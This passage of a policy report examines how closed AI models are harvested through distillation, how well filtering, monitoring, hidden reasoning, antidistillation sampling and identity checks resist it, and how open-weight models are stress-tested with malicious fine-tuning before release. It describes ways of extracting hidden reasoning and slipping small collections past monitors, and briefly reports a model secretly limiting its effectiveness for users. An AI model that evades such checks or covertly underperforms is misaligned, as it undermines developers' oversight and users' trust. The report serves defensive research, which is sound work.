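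A US official told Reuters that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap with American ones, but two people familiar with Chinese developers' operations said it was one factor among several, alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. In the White House's April memorandum, science adviser Michael Kratsios was more cautious than the official, saying that foreign companies could not replicate American models' full capabilities through distillation, according to the Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026).

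Even a reliable estimate of the general effect of distillation would not measure how much hazardous skill a student model gained. Anthropic says its research found that distilling a frontier model can help a student gain dangerous biological or cyber capabilities, even when the collected exchanges contain little about those subjects. Its September report gives no figures for this. The published chemistry experiment is consistent with the finding, but the gains were smaller when the training questions came from subjects further from the target tasks.

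CNAS recommends smaller-scale controlled experiments and closer study of what Chinese developers write about their methods and of the intermediaries that sell access. Evaluators could also test successive open-weight models from an accused company on hazardous tasks. If GLM 5.3 did much better than GLM 5.2 on cyber tests, for example, that would fit Anthropic's account of Zhipu's campaign, but it would not confirm that the campaign caused the improvement, because Zhipu will have changed much else between versions.

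## How far a closed model's safeguards can prevent harvesting

Since the campaigns came to light, closed-model developers have strengthened their defences. They can refuse hazardous questions, monitor for suspicious patterns of use, hide their models' reasoning, alter outputs to make them less useful for training a student model, and check customers' identities. Much of the recent work responds to AI companies that harvest data on an industrial scale, and a defence that stops a company may not stop one person who wants a single hazardous skill.

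### Filtering individual answers

To estimate how much protection comes from filtering out hazardous answers, Kaunismaa and colleagues trained Llama 3.3 70B on two sets of answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The set about hazardous chemistry, which safeguards ought to block, recovered 50.9% of the performance gap. A harmless set recovered 33.7%. The reduction due to filtering is therefore

1 − 33.7 / 50.9 ≈ 0.34

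A filter that blocked every hazardous answer would have cut the gain by about a third. The true protection may be greater, because the researchers removed from the hazardous set any answer that mentioned a chemical from the eight test tasks, and someone who had beaten the filter would have had no reason to do so. The estimate also depends on the choice of harmless data. The harmless set in the main experiment recovered 38.8%, which would put the reduction at only 24%. The estimate of a third uses a harmless set that recovered 33.7%, which is the better comparison because the team generated it in much the same way as the hazardous set.

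A better teacher model can outweigh this protection. Harmless answers from the newer Claude 4 Opus recovered 71.1% of the same gap, more than hazardous answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet did. Filtering Opus would still help somewhat, since training on its hazardous answers would presumably have improved the student even more. But if a developer's model improves while its filter stays equally strict, the answers that pass the filter will improve student models more each year.

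Stricter filtering does not necessarily prevent harvesting. The researchers also tested a demonstration system whose classifiers had withstood thousands of hours of attempts to extract forbidden answers. It refused 99.92% of their benign synthesis questions, but a student trained on a dataset drawn from it still recovered 49.0% of the gap, about the same as the 47.2% recovered with a dataset from an unguarded Claude model.

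That protection would have made the system much less useful to honest users. It answered only about one in 1,250 of the benign questions and would not even name the easiest and safest chemical to make. In an earlier test by its developers, it refused 26% of the chemistry questions in GPQA, a science benchmark. A commercial product could hardly refuse so much. Kaunismaa and colleagues conclude that stopping the remaining transfer would mean blocking even more material that is harmless by any ordinary standard.

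### Monitoring requests and accounts

Monitoring tracks how people use a model over time, so it can detect harvesting even if every request is harmless. Anthropic has built classifiers that look for signs of distillation in its API traffic, along with tools that detect coordinated activity across many accounts. The signs include high volume, repetition and content that would be especially valuable for training. For example, tens of thousands of near-identical data-analysis requests from hundreds of linked accounts suggest a campaign, even though a single request would not be suspicious on its own.

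This approach has worked against large operations, including a proxy network that ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once. According to Clubic's *Anthropic pense avoir trouvé comment protéger Claude de ses copieurs*, Anthropic now sometimes bans accounts less than two hours after a campaign starts. Asianet Newsable reports that OpenAI takes action against thousands to tens of thousands of accounts a week. These figures show how much the companies catch, but not how much they miss. The detection rate is

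detected collections / (detected collections + undetected collections)

and nobody outside the harvesting operations knows the second number in the denominator.

The rate is probably much lower for small collections. Most training runs in the chemistry study used 5,000 answers, whereas the three campaigns that Anthropic disclosed in February involved over 16 million exchanges, about 3,200 times as many.

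Small collectors are also rare among a developer's customers, which makes it hard to act on an alarm. Suppose a monitoring system flags 90% of harvesting accounts and wrongly flags 0.1% of honest ones. If 10,000 accounts out of a million belong to a large campaign, the system will flag 9,000 of them and about 990 honest accounts, so roughly nine in ten alarms will be right. If only ten accounts belong to small collectors, it will flag nine of them and about 1,000 honest accounts. Fewer than one alarm in a hundred will be right, so the developer can't ban everyone it flags. In practice, the system would probably also flag a smaller share of small collectors, because each generates less evidence.

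The content of the requests may not help a monitor much either. Brown and colleagues built their benchmark to test defences that take a user's earlier requests into account, and a monitor that processed the benchmark's subquestions together might detect the forbidden question behind them. But someone collecting training data need not be trying to answer a forbidden question. The questions in the chemistry study were harmless even when taken together, so a monitor would have had to rely mainly on how many there were and how closely they focused on one subject.

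Limits on how many outputs a customer can obtain are more promising against companies than against individuals. The Frontier Model Forum notes that a student model's capability depends partly on how many outputs the collector obtains and partly on the computing power available for training. But on some of the chemistry tasks, more data stopped helping after 500 answers, and a limit low enough to prevent someone from collecting that many would also affect many ordinary customers.

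Monitoring has other drawbacks for honest users. The developer has to keep and compare records of what they ask, and some legitimate work looks like harvesting. For example, a researcher who tests a model on thousands of chemistry questions also sends many similar requests on one subject. In testimony to the US Senate Judiciary Committee, Toner (2026) said that the companies' efforts to detect and prevent misuse had had "mixed success", and that they have to balance preventing misuse against keeping their products easy to access.

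### Hiding the reasoning

OpenAI and Anthropic have recently focused on protecting their models' reasoning traces. OpenAI trains its models to refuse requests for hidden reasoning and uses classifiers to screen requests and replies. Its API also restricts the reuse of reasoning across conversations, models and organisations, according to IT之家.

OpenAI tested these protections with automated attackers that adapted to the model's defences, and pooled the results of six attacking models. The average success rates were much lower against GPT-6.2 Astra with updated safeguards than against GPT-6 Astra with its original ones. The last column of the table shows the average number of attempts per success, calculated from these rates.

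| Reasoning the attacker tried to obtain | GPT-6 Astra, % | GPT-6.2 Astra, % | Attempts per success |
|---|---|---|---|
| From an earlier request | 54.0 | 0.2 | 2 → 500 |
| From the current request | 22.9 | 0.9 | 4 → 111 |

If every attempt had the same chance of success, collecting 1,000 traces from current requests would have taken about 4,400 attempts before the change and 111,000 after it. The extra attempts would also make the collection easier for the monitoring system to detect. But a particular attack may work much more often than the average, and an attacker who found one would keep using it.

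The results come from OpenAI's own test, which compared a new model with new safeguards to an older model with old ones, so they don't show how much each change contributed. According to Tom's Hardware, the attacks that outside researchers demonstrated in July stopped working after the researchers reported them to the companies. That is a good reason to have outsiders test the new safeguards too.

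Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (12 October 2026) says that "early evidence" from real traffic suggests distillers harvest around 90 to 99% less data. The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks* quotes the company as saying that distillers now extract 10 to 100 times fewer reasoning tokens. The two statements appear to describe the same result, since a tenfold fall is 90% and a hundredfold fall is 99%. The reduction therefore concerns hidden reasoning and may not apply to the answers that every customer can see.

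The Tribune's *Anthropic strengthens defences against distillation attacks against Claude* lists several measures that Anthropic used together: controls on moving reasoning data between accounts, a two-stage classifier that blocks extraction attempts, and bans, usage caps and charges for persistent abusers. Anthropic considers the system roughly as robust as the one that stops Claude from helping to build biological weapons. Clubic notes that the evidence comes from internal evaluations and that Anthropic does not know how long the protections will hold against new techniques. A company also can't count the data it fails to detect, so part of the measured fall in harvesting could reflect harvesting that has become harder to detect.

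Even a large percentage reduction can leave enough data for a narrow purpose. If Anthropic had prevented 99% of the 16 million exchanges described in its February report, 160,000 would have remained, 32 times as many as the chemistry study used for most of its training runs. That reduction would seriously set back a company trying to copy Claude's general ability, but it would matter much less to someone who needed a few thousand examples.

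Harvesters can also move to another developer. IBTimes UK's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities* relays a report by The Information, based on anonymous sources, that Anthropic's tighter defences led the two Chinese companies to turn to OpenAI, whose API was reportedly less well protected. Neither company had confirmed this when the article appeared, nor does any public technical evidence. The shift is plausible, though, and would mean that Anthropic's figures overstate the effect of its defences on the total data harvested from closed models.

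The new protections burden honest users a little and Anthropic rather more. Anthropic says its classifier wrongly blocks less than 0.1% of honest requests, which could still mean almost 1,000 in every million. Since 24 September, it has charged for some blocked requests even if Claude produced no answer, so honest customers may pay for requests blocked by mistake. Several developers have had to change their software to comply with new rules on stored reasoning. Those who have not yet done so can use a temporary setting, but Anthropic warns that it can significantly increase output tokens, which customers normally pay for. The company also says it has turned away trillions of tokens of paying traffic to stop distillers.

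The main limitation of hiding a model's reasoning is that its visible outputs remain available, so this safeguard would not have prevented the transfer in the chemistry study or, apparently, in *CyberForge*.

### Altering outputs so that they teach less

Developers could also use antidistillation, which means returning text that remains useful to a reader but makes poor training data. *Antidistillation Sampling* (Savani, Trockman and colleagues, 2025) changes how the teacher model picks each token. The developer cannot know which student model a distiller will train, so the method uses a small proxy model in its place.

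They first calculate which change to the proxy's weights would make it worse at a chosen task. They then make two copies of the proxy, one shifted slightly towards worse performance and one towards better. For each possible next token, they calculate

Δ = [ log p_worse − log p_better ] / 2ε

where p_worse and p_better are the probabilities the two copies assign to the token, and ε is the size of the shift. If Δ is positive, training on the token should push a student towards the worse copy. The teacher then gives each token the weight

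w = p × exp(λΔ)

and picks tokens in proportion to their weights. (The formula assumes the usual setting for randomness.) Here p is the teacher's normal probability, and the developer chooses λ, which determines how strongly the method favours harmful training material.

Suppose the teacher gives one token a probability of 0.6 and another 0.4, and λΔ is 0 for the first and 0.7 for the second. Their weights become 0.6 and about 0.81, so the teacher now picks the second token 57% of the time. Both tokens are reasonable continuations, so a reader may not notice the change. Over a long trace, many such choices make the text worse training data for a student model.

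Savani and colleagues tested antidistillation sampling with a 7-billion-parameter teacher, a 3-billion-parameter Qwen proxy and a 3-billion-parameter Llama student. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, the teacher scored 72% and an ordinary distilled student scored up to 52%. When the researchers made the teacher's choices more random, which reduced its accuracy by 4%, the student still scored about 52%. With the same loss of teacher accuracy, antidistillation sampling reduced the student's score to as low as 40%. In another comparison, the teacher kept 70% accuracy under antidistillation sampling, and training on its traces left the student worse than before. Added randomness alone had that effect only when the teacher's accuracy fell to 20%.

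The method worked even though the proxy and the student came from different model families. But the accuracy of the teacher's final answers does not measure all of the harm to honest users. *Conflict-Aware Logit Adapters for Utility-Preserving Anti-Distillation* (2026) found that the altered reasoning could switch languages or contain meaningless fragments even when the final answer was correct. Users would then be unable to check the answer by reading the reasoning. The paper proposes a method that produces cleaner reasoning traces.

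Visible changes also weaken the defence because a distiller can detect and discard the altered traces, as Hartman and Choraria (2026) point out in *Hiding in Plain Sight*. Their version limits how detectable the changes are and concentrates them on sentences that strongly influence the model's answer. It consistently reduced what student models learned from two teachers with 7 and 12 billion parameters, but the students had only 1 to 3 billion.

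Other papers tested whether a distiller could undo the changes by paraphrasing the traces. *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (2026) rewrites the teacher's traces before release, and paraphrasing them made the student even worse because it further damaged the structure of the reasoning. *Antidistillation is Cheap* (2026) changes the style of the traces, and its effect survived a stronger paraphrasing tool that works on whole paragraphs. These results are encouraging, but both paraphrasing tools are far less capable than a current language model, so neither paper strongly tests what a well-equipped distiller could do.

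*The Distillation Game* (2026) argues that a defence should be judged by its result against the best response available to the distiller, who may select or reweight the most useful examples. In symbols, with A as the distiller's strategy and D as the defence, the developer wants to

minimise over D [ maximum over A of S(A, D) ]

where S is the student's score. Suppose an undefended teacher produces a student that scores 52%, and a defence reduces the score to 40% if the student trains on everything. If a distiller who discards the worst examples can still reach 50%, the defence is worth 2 points, not 12.

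One such response is to train the student further. Javaheri and colleagues criticise the usual practice of testing a student immediately after distillation, because some defences that look effective then fail after reinforcement learning. They conclude that a defence is probably ineffective if it leaves enough information to reconstruct roughly how the teacher reasoned. This is a serious problem for antidistillation, because a trace must be informative to be useful to readers. Reinforcement learning might do less to repair a poisoned dataset in wet-lab biology, where reliable rewards are harder to obtain, but these experiments did not test that.

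The experiments also mostly used small models and tests of mathematics or general knowledge. They concern reasoning traces that the teacher shows to its users, but the leading closed models already hide these traces. To stop a transfer like the one in the chemistry study, a developer would have to alter ordinary answers, where mistakes do more harm. For example, a technician who follows a subtly altered laboratory procedure could waste weeks or get hurt.

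Users may also object to hidden changes on principle. Willison (2026) describes the outcry after Anthropic disclosed in a system card (its technical report on a model) that Claude would, without telling the user, limit its effectiveness on some requests about developing frontier language models. Anthropic apologised in June and promised to make the safeguard visible. The policy was not designed to prevent distillation, but secretly altering answers for that purpose would raise the same objection. If the changes were disclosed with a visible notice, a distiller could use it to identify which answers to discard.

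*Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* also tests watermarks, hidden marks placed in 10% of the traces so that the teacher's owner can later recognise a model trained on them. A watermark could help settle disputes such as the one over Kimi K3. It would not prevent the training, and the teacher's owner could not use it to identify a student model that its developer never shares.

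### Identity checks and trusted access

A vaccine researcher and a would-be attacker may need the answer to the same question, and a filter treats them alike. Under trusted access, a developer gives sensitive capabilities only to users whose identity and purpose it has checked. Kaunismaa and colleagues suggest that providers could restrict scientific capabilities this way or adopt "know your customer" checks like those banks use, though they warn that these measures would be imperfect.

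Given the chemistry results, identity checks are a better fit than stricter filtering. The most useful harmless data came from a fairly narrow area of chemistry, so a developer could require identification there and leave the rest of science open. An honest chemist would complete one check instead of being refused repeatedly. No published experiment has measured how much such checks reduce harvesting.

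Developers already give some users more access to cyber capabilities than others. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, its generally available models have classifiers that block prohibited activity such as malware development, while evaluators and some early-access partners use models with reduced safeguards. These users need the reduced safeguards to measure what a model can do or to carry out defensive work. Anyone who took over one of their accounts could collect hazardous answers, so these accounts need closer monitoring than ordinary ones.

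Applicants can also lie. Anthropic tightened its checks on accounts for education, security research and start-ups because fraudsters exploited those programmes most often. These checks partly burden students, independent researchers and small companies, who may find it harder than a large university to prove that their work is legitimate. Identity checks also reveal little about intent, so a qualified person with a harmful purpose might pass them.

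### What developers, clouds and resellers can see

Monitoring and identity checks depend on information that is split between several companies. CNAS divides the evidence into four kinds: the content of prompts and replies, the customer's identity, the network the request comes from, and behaviour over time. A developer sees all four when customers use its own API, but may see little or nothing when they reach the same model through a cloud provider such as Amazon Web Services.

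| Company | What it can see | What limits its use of that information |
|---|---|---|
| Model developer | All four kinds of evidence on its own API | Little view of use through other companies |
| Cloud provider | All four kinds for the models it hosts | Privacy promises to customers; unclear division of duties with developers |
| Commercial routing service, which passes requests to many models | The link between a customer and the requests sent on their behalf | Little commercial incentive and no obligation to share it |
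| Reseller of unauthorised access | In some cases, the customer's identity, location and prompts | A business that depends on hiding its customers |

Cloud providers have less reason than developers to look for distillation. A developer loses its advantage if a rival copies its model, while a cloud provider earns money from many developers' models, including those of the Chinese companies accused of harvesting. AWS also promises customers that it will not share their prompts or the replies with the model's developer. Honest businesses value that promise and would be worse off without it, but it may also prevent a developer from noticing that someone is harvesting its model's replies.

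Routing services give customers one connection to many models. A service may send requests under its own credentials instead of the customer's, and it may split a customer's requests between several hosts, so that each host sees only part of the pattern. CNAS considers these services unintentional enablers, unlike resellers of unauthorised access. Even those resellers cannot hide a prompt's content from the company that runs the model, because the model has to process it. Content is therefore the most dependable evidence, although it is also the least informative when the harvesters ask only harmless questions.

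The companies could see more of each extraction campaign by sharing evidence. Asianet Newsable reports that OpenAI already gives other developers technical indicators of these campaigns, and Tom's Hardware says OpenAI next plans to extend its protections to versions of its models that partners host. CNAS finds that legal uncertainty slows evidence sharing. Companies worry that it could breach competition law or the Stored Communications Act, a US law that restricts when providers may disclose customers' communications and records.

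CNAS proposes that companies exchange hashes, short codes calculated from suspicious prompts. Matching or similar codes at several companies would suggest a coordinated campaign without revealing what ordinary customers had written. The system would work best against campaigns that repeat similar prompts at more than one company. Someone who collected a few thousand varied answers from a single developer might produce no matches.

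## Testing open weights for this route before release

Developers can tighten a closed model's safeguards after they notice harvesting, but they cannot recall open weights, so they have to estimate before release what other people could turn an open-weight model into. Developers of earlier open models mainly reported how often a model refused unsafe requests, which is weak evidence of what it can do after someone retrains it.

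OpenAI tested gpt-oss-120b, the larger of its two gpt-oss models, before releasing them in August 2025. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI used malicious fine-tuning (MFT) to make the model as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity, then compared it with other models. The paper appears to be the first detailed public account of such a test by a developer deciding whether to publish weights.

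### OpenAI's test of gpt-oss

The simulated attacker had technical expertise, specialised data and at least a million dollars for computing, but could not have built a model like gpt-oss from scratch. The researchers used reinforcement learning to reward the model for complying with unsafe requests. This reduced its refusal rate to nearly zero without damaging its general ability.

For biology, they also trained the model to search the web while reasoning and to answer questions from public and internal datasets. For cybersecurity, they gave it a terminal and a browser and trained it on 264 capture-the-flag puzzles. They kept the professional-level puzzles for the final test.

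The main comparison was with o3, a closed OpenAI model. OpenAI rates a model's biological capability as High if it could give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. OpenAI had judged o3 to be below High, so a version of gpt-oss that did worse than o3 would probably be below it too. The researchers used a helpful-only version of o3 for the biology comparison. They also tested three open-weight models: DeepSeek-R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking.

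| Biology test | Expert score, % | gpt-oss after MFT, compared with experts | Compared with o3 | Compared with other open models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long-form questions on biological threats | About 20 | Higher | Lower | No clear difference |
| Finding errors in published laboratory protocols (ProtocolQA) | 54 | Lower | Lower | Slightly higher than DeepSeek-R1-0528 |
| Troubleshooting unpublished protocols | 36.4 | Lower | Lower | Higher than all three |
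| Multiple-choice questions on tacit knowledge | 80 | Lower | One point higher | About the same as Kimi K2 |

OpenAI did not calculate the expert scores in the same way for every test, so they are only rough markers. The one-point lead over o3 did not hold for the final version of gpt-oss. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that o3 beat that version on the tacit-knowledge test as well. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, ran four further tests. On average, the fine-tuned gpt-oss performed about as well as o3 and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek-R1-0528 with browsing.

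Training improved performance less in cybersecurity than in biology. The fine-tuned model scored three percentage points below o3 on the professional puzzles, and its improvement over the original gpt-oss was within the margin of error. Without hints, no model completed any of five exercises on simulated networks. Wallace and colleagues attribute most failures to general weaknesses, such as poor time management and giving up on promising approaches too soon. Much of the gain in biology came from removing refusals and adding web search. Neither helped in cybersecurity, because the original model never refused the tasks and browsing rarely found anything useful.

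An attacker could also let the model try each puzzle many times. The researchers estimated the benefit with the formula

success after k attempts = 1 − (1 − p)^(k^α)

where p is the chance of success in one attempt and α allows for attempts that fail for the same reason. If α were 0.5, for example, 100 attempts would be worth only 10 independent ones. They estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts per puzzle to solve 75% of the professional set. That many attempts may be practical for someone searching public code for flaws, but would probably alert the defenders of a live network.

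OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that gpt-oss-120b did not reach High in either field, even after MFT. Existing open models also scored close to gpt-oss on most of the biology tests. Both findings contributed to the decision to release gpt-oss. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that they used small training sets and simple software around the model, and did not try further pre-training, any of which could have made the estimate too low.

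### Whether OpenAI included a stronger teacher

In biology, OpenAI did not train gpt-oss to imitate a stronger model's answers. For one dataset, it had o3 insert errors into laboratory protocols from the internet, but it then rewarded gpt-oss for finding the errors rather than training it to copy o3's reasoning about them.

The cyber test included a small distillation experiment. An unreleased predecessor of o3 attempted some of the training puzzles, and the researchers fine-tuned gpt-oss on its successful attempts. They also tried having gpt-oss rewrite the text in its own words before training on it. Neither approach improved gpt-oss's score.

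This result is weak evidence about distillation from stronger teachers. After MFT, gpt-oss was only three points behind o3 on the professional puzzles, so it probably had little to gain from a predecessor of o3. OpenAI had also already trained gpt-oss extensively with methods similar to those used for o3. In *CyberForge*, by contrast, the largest student gained 14.7 points from training on a closed teacher's work on real software. gpt-oss would have far more to gain from a much newer model, such as GPT-6 Astra, than it did from o3's predecessor.

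Wallace and colleagues considered attackers who combine models. Citing Jones and colleagues, they used the helpful-only o3 to represent the most that someone could get from a closed model by jailbreaking it or by splitting a harmful request into harmless parts. In biology, the study supports the claim that gpt-oss stayed below High with the training OpenAI gave it. But because the study used o3 only for comparison, it does not show what would happen if someone also trained gpt-oss on a closed model's answers.

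### What outside reviewers asked for

OpenAI asked SecureBio, the researcher Daniel Kang and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, to review the method. They made 22 recommendations, and OpenAI acted on 11. METR (2025) made 17 of them and marked six as urgent:

- Check the ProtocolQA results more thoroughly
- Train on biology data closer to ProtocolQA
- Show whether more computing at test time raises the scores
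- Explain the assumptions about attackers' money, skill and data
- Separate refusals from inability
- Publish clear criteria for rating a model as High

METR thinks OpenAI implemented five of these and partly addressed the last. None of the six is about training on a stronger model's answers, and neither are the recommendations OpenAI describes in the model card. The two organisations did not publish the full list of recommendations, so a reviewer may still have raised the issue.

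The closest published recommendation was to calculate a combined score for closed and open models, apparently by letting the open model answer whatever the closed one refused. OpenAI declined because closed models had already answered nearly all of its harmless test tasks, so it would have learned little about malicious tasks from a combined score. The score also would have covered only using the two models together, not training one on the other's answers.

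The review was limited. OpenAI considered only recommendations that it could carry out within 14 business days, and METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement that gave OpenAI the right to approve METR's post. OpenAI also did not ask METR whether someone with more resources than the simulated attacker could make the model dangerous. METR's example is a biology start-up that heavily retrains the model and then publishes the new weights for others to build on.

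OpenAI told METR that it had set internal thresholds for High biological and chemical capability in advance, but did not disclose them. Outsiders therefore cannot work out how much further improvement would have taken gpt-oss to High, or whether a five-point gain from distilling a closed model would have been enough.

### Later releases and guidance

Meta's Muse Glimmer is an example of a distilled open model that its developer assessed. Meta trained it on the outputs of Muse Spark, its own larger model, according to Constellation Research's *Meta releases open weight Muse Glimmer model*. NVIDIA (2026), which hosts the 30-billion-parameter model, gives its release date as 10 August 2026.

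Meta's model card, reproduced on Unsloth's *Muse Glimmer 30B* page, compares Glimmer with other open models on six biology and chemistry benchmarks. Glimmer scored 37.0% on a virology troubleshooting test, while two models of similar size scored 33.7% and 43.5% and the larger Kimi K3 scored 48.0%. Meta concluded that releasing Glimmer was unlikely to enable new threats. Meta did not measure cyber risk separately, but inferred that it was moderate or lower because Glimmer is broadly weaker than Muse Spark 1.0, which had received that rating.

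This inference is reasonable for the model that Meta released. It is weaker for modified versions of Glimmer, because anyone can train the model further with a different teacher, and the card reports no tests of malicious fine-tuning. Meta also offers developers Muse Spark 1.1 through an API and reports that it improves on the earlier version in a variety of domains, so the teacher behind Meta's inference is no longer the strongest model in its family.

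Z.AI (Zhipu) released GLM-5.3 in stages. Approved security partners tested the model first, other users then gained access, and Z.AI published the weights after completing its safety evaluations. The company describes this sequence in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), which it wrote with Concordia AI, a Chinese social enterprise that works on AI safety. The framework calls worst-case testing under adversarial fine-tuning "a necessary step" for open-weight release. It gives no results from the GLM-5.3 evaluations.

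The framework does not cover distilling a closed model into an open-weight one. It mentions distillation only as one of several modifications, such as model merging, that could defeat a model's built-in safeguards. This is a notable gap because Anthropic says Z.AI itself collected puzzle solutions from an American model before releasing GLM-5.3.

Researchers have also applied malicious fine-tuning to more specialised models. *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (2025) introduces a set of tests for models trained on biological sequences. One test measures how far a fine-tuned model's new skill extends to sequences it has not seen. According to the paper, methods for bringing out these models' full ability are underexplored.

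Tse and colleagues report that the Code of Practice under the EU AI Act requires providers of openly licensed models with systemic risk to evaluate them and test them adversarially. Providers still have to decide which attacker to simulate and which data that attacker could obtain. None of the developers discussed here reports testing its open model by training it on answers from a closed model whose safeguards were on.

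### Choosing the teacher

An evaluator can add distillation to an ordinary MFT test by including a teacher model's answers in the training data. If the teacher is a public model with its safeguards on, the test shows what someone could gain from answers the developer currently allows. If the teacher is a helpful-only model, the test gives a rough upper bound on what the same attacker could gain if every safeguard failed. The bound is rough because a more skilful attacker might choose better questions or add more reinforcement learning.

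The test also needs the control that the chemistry study lacked, a version of the student trained on answers from the best open-weight teacher. All versions should use the same number of answers and the same training budget, because otherwise gains from longer training could be mistaken for gains from a better teacher.

Evaluators should ask the closed model's developer for permission to collect the model's answers, because unauthorised collection could breach the terms of use and the developer's monitoring might stop the test. Permission makes the test less realistic, because an approved account may avoid the monitoring and bans that an attacker would face. Evaluators therefore have to estimate separately how many answers an attacker could collect before the developer intervened. The report should also give the closed model's version and the test date, because the model's safeguards may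 change.

### Choosing the attacker's budget

Tse and colleagues distinguish four types of people who might misuse an open model. Ordinary users rely on existing tools, while skilled developers can fine-tune a model on a single machine. Professional teams can do full fine-tuning and build agents around the model. The best-resourced groups have money, data and expertise comparable to the original developer's.

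An evaluator should simulate at least one well-resourced attacker, even if few people fit that description. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) observes that many users lack the skill or incentive to remove a model's safeguards. But a professional team can do the training and publish the result, which ordinary users can then download and run.

The test's budget has to cover collecting the teacher model's answers as well as computing. Training may take little computing once the answers exist. Lbath and colleagues used a single chip for each student model. An evaluator could train the student on different numbers of answers and plot the scores. If the score is still rising at the largest number, the test has not measured the worst case.

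### Choosing tasks and handling the model

Most of OpenAI's biology tests used harmless tasks, such as finding a mistake in an ordinary laboratory protocol, that require some of the same skills as hazardous work. More people can safely check these tasks, and leaking them does less damage. A model that scores well may still be unable to do the hazardous work, but a poor score suggests that it lacks an important skill.

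Harmless tasks can hide the difference between learning from a guarded teacher and learning from a helpful-only one. If the guarded teacher answers every question in the test, the two students may score alike, and the evaluator would then underestimate how much the safeguards help on hazardous tasks. A small set of restricted tasks that the guarded teacher refuses, written and graded by authorised experts, would show the safeguards' effect.

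The test tasks must not appear in the training data. OpenAI reduced the risk of overlap by asking scientists for protocols they had used themselves that were not available online. It also blocked websites that contained answers to its cyber puzzles. An evaluator who has a teacher model write thousands of training answers should also check those answers for close matches to the test tasks, because otherwise the student model may only have memorised part of the test.

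OpenAI kept its fine-tuned weights private and published only a general account of the training. If a test includes a teacher, the collected answers need the same care, particularly those from a helpful-only model, because anyone who obtained them could train another student. A sensible plan would limit access to a few named people, keep the weights on isolated machines and set a date for deleting the weights, intermediate copies and hazardous answers. The evaluator can keep the scores and a restricted description of the method, but will have to repeat the training for any retest after the deletion.

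### Deciding when to retest

Tse and colleagues recommend retesting after a material change in the open model's training data, training methods, architecture, tools or form of release. For distillation, a new teacher model should also trigger a retest, because the chemistry study found that the same student learned more from newer closed models. A marked weakening of a major closed model's safeguards would be another reason to retest.

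Kaunismaa and colleagues likewise suggest that developers of open models test for this uplift before release and allow for improvements in frontier models. Released weights cannot be recalled, but retesting them can still show developers of closed models that their models' answers have become more dangerous in combination with a particular open model, and help the open model's developer decide about its next release.

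### A worked example

Suppose a developer decides, before testing an open-weight model on a cyber benchmark, that a score of 55 would make the model too dangerous to release. The figures in this example are invented.

| Version of the open model | Score |
|---|---|
| Original model | 30 |
| MFT alone | 42 |
| MFT with answers from a guarded teacher | 49 |
| MFT with answers from a helpful-only teacher | 58 |

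MFT alone adds 12 points and leaves the model 13 points below the threshold. If the developer stopped testing there, it could conclude that an attacker with similar resources but no teacher model would probably not reach the threshold, but it could not conclude this about an attacker who collects a closed model's answers.

The guarded teacher's answers add another 7 points and reduce the margin from 13 to 6. The developer can say that this route did not reach the threshold with this teacher, this number of answers and this training budget. It cannot yet attribute all 7 points to the closed teacher. If training on the best open-weight teacher's answers produced a score of 47, the closed teacher would account for only 2 of the 7 points.

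The helpful-only teacher adds 16 points to MFT, while guarded answers add 7, or about 44% as much. The 9-point difference is an estimate of how much of the gain the closed model's safeguards prevent. The attacker gets the other 7 points without defeating the safeguards.

The score of 58 shows that the model can learn enough from this teacher to cross the threshold, but not that someone with an ordinary account can make it dangerous today. The safety of a release would therefore depend partly on safeguards that the open model's developer does not control. If an attacker found a reliable way past them, the developer could not withdraw the weights.

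Measurement error also affects the decision. If each score had a standard error of 2.5 points, the 95% interval would be about 44 to 54 for the guarded teacher and 53 to 63 for the helpful-only one. The guarded interval would end just below the threshold, and the helpful-only interval would include it. The developer should set the threshold and the required margin before seeing the scores, or it will be tempted to choose a margin that permits the release.

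Under Tse and colleagues' scheme, unrestricted release is appropriate only if the risk stays broadly acceptable after malicious fine-tuning. These scores would not clearly meet that standard. The developer could offer the model through an API or give the weights only to approved users while it investigated further. It could also retrain the model on data with less hazardous material and repeat the test. If the helpful-only version had scored 48, with the same margin of error, the case for release would be much stronger because it would not depend on the closed model's safeguards.

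### Objections to testing

The test could create the model it is meant to warn about, and someone might steal the weights or an employee might misuse them. OpenAI has already accepted a similar risk by training and storing its MFT models. The extra danger is probably small for a developer that owns a helpful-only teacher, since the teacher is usually more capable than the student. The danger is greater for an organisation that has never held such a model, which is a good reason to leave that part of the test to a well-secured laboratory or a government institute.

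Evaluators can reduce the risk further by starting with harmless tasks and a guarded teacher, and using a helpful-only teacher only if the result leaves too little margin. This way, they avoid creating the most dangerous student when the guarded result already rules out release. Starting with the helpful-only teacher can save time, because a score well below the threshold would make the guarded test largely unnecessary, but it creates the more dangerous student from the start.

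Small developers may have little money and no strong teacher model. Even OpenAI lacked the capacity to run MFT on every model in its comparison. Any developer can buy access to a teacher with safeguards, but using a helpful-only one requires its owner's help. The owner could train and test the student for the developer without handing over the helpful-only model or its answers. An open-weight teacher is a cheaper substitute, but testing with one will underestimate the risk if the best closed model is far ahead of it.

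Many small developers would not need the full test. Tse and colleagues recommend lighter checks for models well below the frontier, and small student models in the cyber experiments recovered much less of their teacher's skill than large ones. But a low score before training is not enough to exempt a model, because distillation is meant to raise that score. A brief test with a guarded or open-weight teacher would show whether the model improves quickly enough to justify the full test.

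The hardest problem is that the weights will still be available when much better teachers exist. No test can include those teachers, but an evaluator can estimate how sensitive the result is to them. In the worked example, suppose that the closed teacher scores 70 on the same benchmark when it does not refuse. Its guarded answers closed 7 of the 28 points between MFT alone and the teacher, or 25%. If that share stayed the same, the student's score with a new guarded teacher would be

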